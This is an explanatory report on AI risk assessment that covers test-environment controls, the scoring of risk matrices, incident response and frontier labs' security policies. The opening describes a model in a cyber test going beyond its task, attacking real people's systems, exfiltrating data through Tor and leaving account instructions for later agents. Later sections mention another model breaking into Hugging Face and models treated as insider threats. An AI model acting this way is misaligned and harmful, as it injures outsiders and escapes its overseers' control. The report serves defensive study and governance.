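The activity began on July 25, and nobody noticed until July 28, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. Monitoring the test itself could have caught the activity days earlier. UK AISI also found errors in some task instructions, which made the challenge look unsolvable to the model unless it went beyond the intended task. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the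 model had everything it needed and still went beyond the task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or about 21%. The usual confidence interval would be wrong for that figure because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

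Nobody had told the model to leave real people alone, but the follow-up research suggests that such an instruction would be a weak control. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of events to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

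Models differ a lot in this respect. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Testers can't know in advance which kind of model they are testing. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

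The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made three changes. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists them as tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. The institute had support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cybersecurity, and resumed most testing around October 1. It also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

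UK AISI had chosen to allow internet access, but in other tests that summer, the testers believed there was none. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact, two had noticed nothing until it told them. The commentary recommends that testers keep a record of the configuration behind every run, so that if they discover a mistake months later, they can tell which results it affected.

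### Duties and advice

There is plenty of guidance on testing before release, but almost all of it is voluntary. US federal agencies, however, must assess their SP 800-53 controls before they authorise a system. Most other organisations must test only if a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

Britain's code of practice, which the government developed with the NCSC, is voluntary. It says that developers "shall" test what they release and that the organisations operating a system "shall" test it before deployment, but "shall" binds only organisations that claim to follow the code. The code only recommends independent testers, using the weaker "should". UK AISI is also working on best practice for the most advanced developers, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute doesn't seek to impose requirements. OWASP's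 list for LLM applications advises developers to simulate attacks regularly and to treat the model as an untrusted user.

The newest guidance covers how to run the tests themselves safely. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that NIST's CAISSI and two US security agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies advise operators to let an agent connect only to approved addresses and to route that traffic through a monitored gateway. Operators should also attack their own containment and monitoring before relying on either, and bring in outside evaluators. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a test starts or resumes. The agencies also ask operators to report near misses voluntarily, in addition to any incident reports the law already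 requires.

Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds that testers should use login details that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits the results of the Mythos 5 replays. OpenAI has gone further than either document in one respect. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

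The support assistant is much less capable than Mythos 5, but its test could still do damage. If the testers used the live refund tool with human approval switched off, the nine successful e-mails could pay out up to $1,800 of real money. If the test assistant could search real records and send e-mail, a successful attack might disclose a real customer's address. The company should add testing to its mapping as a place where risks arise, with at least these rows:

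| Risk during testing | Control | How to check it first |
|---|---|---|
| The test pays real refunds | A dummy refund tool with no link to the bank | Request a refund and confirm that no money moves |
| The test discloses real customer data | Invented customers and records | Search the test database for a real customer's name |
| The assistant e-mails outsiders | Outgoing mail goes only to a test inbox | Send a message to an outside address and confirm that it never arrives |
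| Someone steals the log of successful attacks | Only the testers can open it | Try to open it from an ordinary employee's account |
| A test gets out of hand | A person watches the run and can stop it | Rehearse the shutdown |

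## Scoring the remaining risk and updating the mapping

In the support company's test, about 15% of planted instructions got past the filter. Someone now has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough to release. Most organisations start by giving each risk a score. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide that volunteers update continuously, describes the usual routine. Assessors estimate each risk's likelihood and impact, plot the risks on a coloured grid called a heat map, and deal with the worst first.

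### Likelihood times impact

In the common version, an assessor rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings to get a score from 1 to 25. The support company might define its levels like this.

| Level | Likelihood: successful events a year | Impact: cost of each event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under $100 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | $100 to $999 |
| 3 | 10 to 49 | $1,000 to $9,999 |
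| 4 | 50 to 199 | $10,000 to $99,999 |
| 5 | 200 or more | $100,000 or more |

The numbers 1 to 5 are ranks. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying two levels has no clear meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", and that replacing them with numbers only makes the calculation look legitimate.

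Multiplying likelihood by impact can give very different risks the same score. Suppose the assistant sends a duplicate $10 voucher 300 times a year. This costs $3,000 a year and scores 5 (5×1). A $2 million theft that happens once in 20 years also scores 5 (1×5), but it costs an average of $100,000 a year. The company could easily absorb the cost of the vouchers, while the theft might bankrupt it.

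The ranking can even put a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats an example in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first gets a medium rating and the second a high one, but the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

Assessors also disagree about the levels. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers foresee harms from AI, seven raters judged 895 harms, with three raters per harm. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their average agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Expertise doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated chatbot replies about mental health, and a single expert's rating of the likelihood of harm had a reliability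 of 0.161. Much of the disagreement was systematic because the experts held different views of what a chatbot should do, and averaging their scores would have hidden this.

Raters can agree much more often when they follow a detailed procedure. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, had eight people rate 25 threats. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band about 92% of the time. They had practised on two examples, and they answered 21 specific questions about each threat instead of picking a level directly. The questionnaire also specified which system design they were judging. The 92% isn't corrected for chance, so even careless raters could agree that often if most of the threats belonged in one band. Still, the support company could copy the method with little effort by defining its levels in numbers and having two people score each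 risk separately.

The company should also keep to one scoring method. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared public systems for scoring software vulnerabilities and found that they agreed barely more than chance would predict, apparently because they assess different things. If the company changed methods between releases, it couldn't tell whether a lower score meant a safer assistant.

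*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix the multiplication method by using likelihood times impact only as a first layer. It converts the product to 1 − e^(−*k* × likelihood × impact), where *k* sets how steeply the score rises, and then adjusts for factors such as the setting and the safeguards in place. Because the first layer depends only on the product, a likelihood of 1 with an impact of 5 still scores the same as a likelihood of 5 with an impact of 1, and only the later adjustments can separate them. Likelihood is based on how often each kind of failure appears in a public database of over 1,200 AI incidents, which may be a poor guide to the risks of one company's refund tool.

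Krisper would abandon such scores and estimate actual frequencies and costs as ranges. His research group was building a tool for this, so he isn't neutral, but the mathematical objections are sound. In practice, a company often has no data for the ranges, though the support company has some for R4, the risk that the assistant follows instructions hidden in an e-mail.

### From a score to a release decision

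Before the test, the team guesses that 500 e-mails with planted instructions will arrive each year and assumes that the filter will just meet its 5% pass mark. That means 25 successful attacks a year, so likelihood is 3. A bad refund costs at most $200, but disclosing a customer's record could cost several thousand dollars, so the team also sets impact at 3, which gives R4 a score of 9.

At the measured rate of 15%, the team should expect 75 successes, which raises the likelihood to 4 and the score to 12. The expected number of successes has tripled, but the score has risen by only a third. The test's confidence interval of 8% to 26% corresponds to between 40 and 130 successes, and 40 is still level 3. R4 could therefore be a 9 or a 12, which a single score doesn't show.

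Suppose the company decided in advance that the head of customer support can release a system whose risks all score below 10, that an executive must accept any risk from 10 to 14, and that a score of 15 or more blocks the release. R4 now needs an executive's acceptance. The company could use any of the four risk treatments that OWASP AI Exchange lists. It can mitigate R4 by improving the filter, transfer it by buying insurance, avoid it by removing the refund tool, or accept it.

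The executive will want to know how much accepting the risk might cost. An employee must approve every refund. Suppose staff wrongly approved 5 of 50 fraudulent requests when the company tested this step. At that rate, about 10% of the 75 requests would get through, which means seven or eight refunds a year, costing up to $1,500. The pessimistic ends of both confidence intervals give about 28 refunds and $5,600. These figures are more useful than a score of 12 because the executive can compare them with the cost of delaying the launch. They still depend on the guess of 500 e-mails, and a fraudster who found a message that works would send it repeatedly.

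The refund estimate also leaves out the risk of disclosure. The company still has no control against the model revealing personal details it memorised, so the executive needs to see that risk in writing. The record of the decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release, with human approval of every refund |
| Test evidence | Filter failed: 9 of 60 attacks succeeded. Staff wrongly approved 5 of 50 fraudulent requests |
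| Residual risk | R4 scores 12. Bad refunds may cost $1,500 a year, or $5,600 on pessimistic assumptions. The model may reveal memorised details, at unknown cost |
| Conditions | Human approval stays on. Engineers improve the filter and test it again within 90 days |
| Accepted by | Ingrid Falk, chief operating officer |
| Expires | After 90 days, or earlier if the model, its data sources or its tools change |

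The mapping still lists the filter as a failure. Falk has accepted the consequences for 90 days, which is more honest than raising the pass mark to 15% after the fact. She could also reasonably have refused to accept them until someone had tested what the model memorised.

The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to pay for reducing it. For US federal agencies, control CA-6 in SP 800-53 covers this. ATO Pathways, a website that reproduces the text, describes authorisation as a decision by senior officials who "explicitly accept the risk" and also oversee budgets. An engineer who built the filter doesn't control the budget and would be judging their own work.

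The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lets the owner of an AI system depart from the standard controls if the owner documents each departure for the official who authorises the system. If a departure leaves a risk unmitigated, the owner must track that risk in an action plan until it is closed. The conditions in Falk's record serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

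### Rules that a computer can run

Falk's decision rests on several judgements that another team might have made differently. Huang and colleagues try to settle such judgements in advance, by writing them down as rules. Software can then calculate the same result from the same scores every time. Their framework estimates how feasible each ATLAS attack technique is, given the controls that an assessor can see evidence for. It works in four steps:

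1. **Find the evidence.** The framework has 62 controls, and each one specifies what the assessor should inspect. For vulnerability scanning, this includes the configuration files of common scanning tools.
2. **Score each control from 0 to 3.** Scanning gets 0 if it never happens, 1 if it is occasional, 2 if it is scheduled, and 3 if it is scheduled and also blocks unsafe changes to the code. A control without visible evidence gets 0.
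3. **Calculate the strength of each mitigation.** Of the controls that the researchers linked to each ATLAS mitigation, some are mandatory, while others can compensate for one another.
4. **Calculate the feasibility of each technique from 0 to 3.** The researchers divided each technique's mitigations into core ones, which directly block the attack, and optional ones, which add further protection.

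The formula for the third step is:

mitigation strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

The formula uses the scores of the weakest mandatory control and the strongest compensating control. If a mitigation has no controls of one type, that part of the formula counts as 3.

For the fourth step, the software goes down this list and stops at the first rule that fits.

| Feasibility | Rule |
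|---|---|
| 3 (easiest for the attacker) | Any core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | Any core mitigation has strength 1, or any optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | Any core mitigation has strength 2, or any optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 (hardest) | All core mitigations have strength 3, and all optional ones have at least 2 |

If *k* is the strength of the weakest core mitigation and *o* that of the weakest optional one, the four rules amount to a single formula:

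feasibility = max(3 − *k*, 2 − *o*, 0)

For example, suppose a core mitigation against prompt injection has two mandatory controls, an input filter that scores 2 and attack testing that scores 1, and two compensating controls, monitoring that scores 0 and human approval that scores 3. Its strength is min(1, 3) = 1. If the other core mitigations are stronger and the weakest optional one has strength 2, feasibility is max(3 − 1, 2 − 2, 0) = 2. Better monitoring would not change the strength, because human approval already compensates for it. More systematic testing would raise the testing score to 2 and lower the feasibility to 1.

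The system's owner separately rates each technique's impact from 0 to 3. Huang and colleagues compare whole systems by multiplying feasibility by impact for each technique and adding up the results. Multiplying ranks is a long-known problem, so they treat this summary index as a rough guide and give more weight to the number of techniques at each level.

### What the researchers proved

Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that looks for a counterexample among all the allowed combinations of scores. They checked four properties.

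| Property | Meaning | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Every mitigation strength and feasibility stays between 0 and 3 | 86 |
| Totality | Every combination of scores gives a result for every technique | 54 |
| Consistent ordering | The result always comes from the highest rule that fits | 108 |
| Monotonicity | Improving a control never makes an attack more feasible | 54 |

The solver found no counterexample in any of the 302 checks, so the four properties hold for the rules as written. Monotonicity is probably the most valuable in practice, because without it a team might be able to improve its result by removing a control. It is also unsurprising, since the formulas only take the highest and lowest of several scores, and raising one score can't reduce the highest or the lowest.

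### Five projects before and after

The researchers applied the framework to five open-source projects. KServe, TorchServe and vLLM are software for running AI models, Ultralytics is for computer vision, and Cassava Example is a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. Only 15 of the 62 controls could leave evidence in a public code repository, so the researchers scored those 15, which was enough to assess 54 techniques. They set every impact to 2. They then recalculated the results as if each project had perfect scores on eight of the controls, including scanning, fixed software versions and an incident-response plan. (One of the eight didn't apply to Ultralytics.)

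| Project | Summary index | Techniques at feasibility 3 | Techniques at feasibility 0 | Worst technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 → 184 | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| vLLM | 232 → 210 | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| Ultralytics | 298 → 256 | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| TorchServe | 268 → 230 | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| Cassava Example | 324 → 266 | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |

The index fell by 7% to 18%, but the highest technique score stayed at 6 in every project. With impact fixed at 2, a technique scores 6 whenever its feasibility is 3, and a single core mitigation with strength 0 is enough to make its feasibility 3. The eight improved controls didn't include access control, rate limits or abuse detection, so techniques that relied on the absence of such controls stayed as feasible as before, no matter how much scanning improved.

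KServe's index fell 14 points entirely because seven techniques, which were already fairly hard, moved from feasibility 1 to 0. The 19 easiest attacks were as easy as before. A manager who saw only the index would miss this and think that the project had become somewhat safer overall.

In a more realistic trial, the researchers added two controls to copies of KServe and vLLM, a code scanner and an automatically generated list of software components. The score for one technique in each project fell from 1 to 0. The effect was small, but anyone can trace it to particular files, which is the framework's main advantage over an assessor's opinion.

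### What the proofs leave open

The proofs cover what happens after a person has scored the controls. When a second assessor scored two of the projects from the same files, the scores matched the first assessor's in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. This may be too optimistic, because a 0 for a mandatory control can push a technique straight to feasibility 3, and in 7 of the 12 disagreements only one assessor gave a 0. In one of these, KServe's vulnerability scanning, the scores were 0 and 2.

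The links between mitigations and controls matter even more. The researchers recalculated the scores with two other sets of rules. When every linked control was mandatory, all five projects scored the maximum of 324 both before and after the improvements. When any one control was enough, KServe's score fell from 192 to 172 and Cassava Example's from 324 to 248. All three versions take only the highest and lowest scores, so each would have the same four properties, and the proofs can't show which is closest to what an attacker could do.

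The scores also reflect how thorough a control appears more than whether it works. For red-team testing, a system gets a 3 if the tests are routine and automated, whatever they find. The support company could get that 3 by running its e-mail attacks every night, even if 15% of them succeeded each time. To test the feasibility scores, researchers would have to attack the systems and check whether techniques with a 3 succeed more often than those with a 0. Huang and colleagues didn't do this, and they don't present the levels as probabilities.

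The framework would still help the support company notice when a control disappears between releases. The results of the company's own attacks are better evidence for deciding whether to release.

### When to reassess

Falk accepted the risk of the assistant in its current form, but it will change. DoD notes that AI systems may change during operation through updated training data, added models or a new technical approach. US agencies can handle this with ongoing authorisation, in which an official repeatedly decides whether to accept the risk. The software company Rise8 gives the official definition, which allows either a date or an event to prompt a new decision. The support company needs both, because a yearly review would miss a tool added in February and reviews after each change would miss a control that has slowly stopped working.

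Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. The mapping helps here because it shows which rows a change affects.

| Trigger | Example | Rows to reopen | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The company fine-tunes a newer open-weight model | R1 to R5 | Check the tickets and the signature, test access to the new weights, and repeat the e-mail attacks |
| New data source | The assistant starts reading PDF attachments | R4, R5 | Plant instructions inside PDFs |
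| New tool | The assistant can change delivery addresses | R4, R6 | Add a row for diverted parcels, and test approval of address changes |
| New catalogue release | ATLAS adds a technique | Any row it could affect | Decide whether the technique applies before testing anything |
| More attacks | Logs show 2,000 planted instructions a year instead of 500 | R4 | Recalculate the score |
| Incident | A customer receives somebody else's address | R5 | Find the cause, then repeat the test of the control that failed |

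The increase in attacks is easy to overlook because nothing in the assistant has changed. At a 15% success rate, 2,000 attempts would give 300 successes a year. Likelihood would rise to 5 and the score to 15, enough to block a release under the company's rule. Somebody therefore has to check the logs to see whether the assumption of 500 e-mails still holds.

The new tool is the most dangerous change in the table. The company's $200 cap and order check apply only to refunds, so a fraudster who redirected a $2,000 parcel would bypass both.

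### Learning from incidents

An incident is an unplanned test of the mapping. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts ordinary incident response to AI, with phases for preparation, detection and analysis, containment, recovery, and review. It includes sample playbooks, or step-by-step instructions, for incidents such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts CoSAI, argues in its announcement, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025), that traditional frameworks weren't designed for such attacks.

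Preparation matters more than usual because a model's replies vary. Investigators who have only the fraudster's e-mail may be unable to reproduce what happened. CoSAI recommends recording the full input, the raw output, the model version, the documents the model retrieved and the tools it used. It also recommends tracking which user inputs end up in training data. With that record, the support company could find every ticket from a known fraudster before it trains the next model.

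Suppose the company learns from its logs that an e-mail led to three bad refunds. Following CoSAI's advice, it would save copies of the evidence, disable the refund tool, and correct the cause, then try to reproduce the attack before switching the tool back on. Within a week or two of resolving the incident, staff from several teams would meet to review it and ask whether the cause was a design flaw, a badly implemented control, an operational failure or a new attack technique. They would give each improvement an owner and a deadline, and add the lessons to the risk register and the threat model.

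The incident matches R4 and R6, so the company would mainly have to find out why the controls failed. It would replace the old test evidence with what it learned and rescore both risks. Falk would also have to decide whether she still accepted them.

Other incidents don't match any row. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she is entitled to a $900 refund, which company policy doesn't allow, and she takes the company to court. No attacker was involved, the refund tool paid nothing, and no data leaked. None of the six risks covers a false promise, although the Canadian airline lost its case over something very similar. The company should add a row, R7, and then ask why it was missing. The team probably looked for ways to misuse the refund tool and didn't consider that the assistant's replies could make the company liable. If so, it may have missed other risks from the replies, such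 as false promises about delivery dates or discounts.

CoSAI also asks reviewers to establish whether the attacker used a known technique. If ATLAS lists the technique but the mapping has no row for it, the company missed it when identifying risks and should check what else it missed in the same part of the system. If nobody has recorded the technique, CoSAI suggests submitting it to ATLAS so that other organisations can add it to their own mappings.

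Adding R7 without a control lowers coverage from 6 out of 6 to 6 out of 7, or about 86%, even though the assistant is no more dangerous than before and the company understands it better. A manager who treats coverage as a target would see only the drop. Staff who expect criticism for it may prefer to record the false promise under R6, where it would appear to have three controls that in fact do nothing about it.

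## How frontier AI companies tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards

The support company has to work out what could go wrong in one product. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most powerful models, has to consider what anyone might do with its model, including someone who steals it. Nobody could list every such use, so these companies tie safeguards to what the model can do.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers 12 companies with published policies. Most of them tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. If an evaluation indicates that a model has that ability, the company's framework calls for safeguards of a certain strength. Deployment safeguards limit what users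 can get out of the model, and security safeguards protect it from being stolen or altered.

The theft of model weights is a useful risk for comparing the frameworks because it defeats many other safeguards. A filter on the developer's servers does nothing once a thief runs the model elsewhere, and the thief can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Someone could also steal a model before its release and before the company has finished evaluating it.

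### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for securing model weights comes from RAND's 2024 report on the subject, which sorts 38 kinds of attack into nine groups. Some attacks are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or using an employee's stolen password. Others require physical access, a compromised supplier, or an employee the attacker has bribed or threatened. One group is specific to AI and includes copying a model by training another model on its answers.

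RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and described the security that would probably stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
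| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The security levels are not evenly spaced. SL5 is meant to stop attackers who can spend 100 times as much as those SL4 is meant to stop. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

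The levels have lasted partly because they are defined by the attacker, whereas a list of recommended products would have dated quickly. But an attacker with the same budget can now mount a stronger attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that its Astra model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. With such a model, ten criminals could do work that once took many more people, and a company that could stop ten criminals in 2024 might need stronger defences to do so today.

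The frameworks still use RAND's levels, although several later documents extend them. RAND's 2026 lifecycle guide covers training data and other assets as well as weights, and Google DeepMind has added an intermediate level. Companies also increasingly treat their own models as possible insider threats. A model with access to internal systems could help steal weights or alter its successor.

### Three frameworks for one risk

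Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds, and three of them call for protection against theft:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** If a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make these, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft. One example is central control of third-party applications and software updates.
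- **Novel weapons.** If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, security should be roughly at SL4.
- **Automated research.** If AI could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress, security should again be roughly at SL4. It should also stop malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

These are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. A separate column lists its own plans, which offer weaker protection against theft. For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic plans to maintain protections at least as strong as its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For automated research, it promises ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, and AI tools that search those logs for threats, but it doesn't promise SL4.

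Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a 2024 description of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would get only temporary access to model weights, and would need a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval. The company would plant fake weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. These plans were not binding, but they give a better idea of what ASL-3 means than the current policy does.

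In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that insiders added little risk because few employees could steal a model. That reasoning is plausible for the weapons thresholds. However, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the matching numbers, because SL3 covers insiders.

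OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The second rule is more useful against theft because it applies whether or not OpenAI plans a release. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

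Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In February 2025, the company added recommended security levels to identify where it most needed to keep model weights from leaving the company (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a second type of threshold, the tracked capability level, and a heightened "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, counts Security Level 2+ among the main improvements but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

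| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; being rewritten | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four, three of which mention theft | High and Critical | Critical and tracked capability levels |
| Security against theft | At least ASL-3 as its own plan for weapons risks; roughly SL4 recommended to the industry for the more dangerous models | Security controls at High in biology or chemistry; safeguards during development at Critical | Numbered security levels, including 2+ |
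| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Mostly internal judgement |

Anthropic's SL4 entry in the table is a recommendation that the company doesn't promise to follow alone, while Google DeepMind's 2+ is a standard in its own framework. The companies' thresholds also differ, so the levels may apply to models with different abilities. The higher number therefore doesn't show that Anthropic aims for stronger security.

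### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The biggest change of 2026 came on February 24, when Anthropic (2026) announced Version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

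Anthropic's argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts only as long as the lead.
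- All its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own are worse. The delay lasts until it matches them.

Neither covers a close race against at least one careless rival. That may be the most likely situation, and it is the one where a company would find it hardest to pause voluntarily. Anthropic can still pause in that case under the policy, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

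In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the result a plan rather than a set of commitments and objects that people had relied on the earlier promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei pointed out that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but delayed general release until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. That delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes wait without a binding rule, but it can't show what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing its place at the frontier.

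The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report on its models. It replaces fixed lists of future controls with a requirement to argue that the risk is low. This lets engineers use better controls as they appear, but it makes the mapping harder for outsiders to audit, because the strength of an argument is more open to dispute than the existence of a listed control.

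OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it had set a threshold but had not finished its response to a model reaching it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based largely on evaluations from the previous few days. Astra's weights already existed by then, so any extra security for them came after the capability it was meant to protect. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given.

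Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The second version still appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

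### What the EU's code requires

These policies are voluntary, although they influenced the laws that followed. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

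The code's chapter on safety and security asks each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. They must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. The company then chooses measures that meet the goal. An appendix sets out what these should cover:

- **Stored weights.** The company keeps a register of every place that holds them, encrypts them, and restricts and monitors access.
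- **Access through software.** It hardens the internal tools that can reach the weights.
- **Insiders.** It screens staff and also guards against models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage its work.
- **Assurance.** It brings in outside reviewers and tests its defences with simulated attacks.

A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. An earlier draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final code leaves each signatory to define its own security goal, so two companies could both comply while preparing for rather different attackers.

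The code exempts a model from its security commitment if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A competitor's release could therefore suddenly exempt a developer's model. The reasoning applies less well to a model that may have memorised private data, like the support company's.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. Each company's legal document may not include everything in its voluntary one, so readers need to check which document contains a given promise.

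### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show how the mapping works in a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so everyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with the first Fable and Mythos models, when it limited Mythos mainly to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

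The safeguards work partly by sending blocked requests to other models. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about penetration testing, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A blocked biology request goes to Opus 5. The table includes a row for a thief because the safeguards in the other rows depend on systems that Anthropic controls.

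| Person or organisation | Access | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Any user | Fable 5.2 | Classifiers block high-risk requests and a weaker model answers |
| Claude Enterprise customer | Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code | The tool limits the model to a defensive task |
| Verified organisation | Mythos 5.2 | Vetting before access, and fewer restrictions afterwards |
| Someone who steals the weights | The underlying model | None of the access checks or external classifiers |

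Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Fable's classifiers, so the difference between Fable and Mythos would not matter. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give well-resourced attackers significant help with chemical and biological weapons. A company that releases a public version with safeguards still has to protect the weights according to what the model can do without them. The mapping should list Fable's classifiers as a control against misuse by customers, but not against theft.

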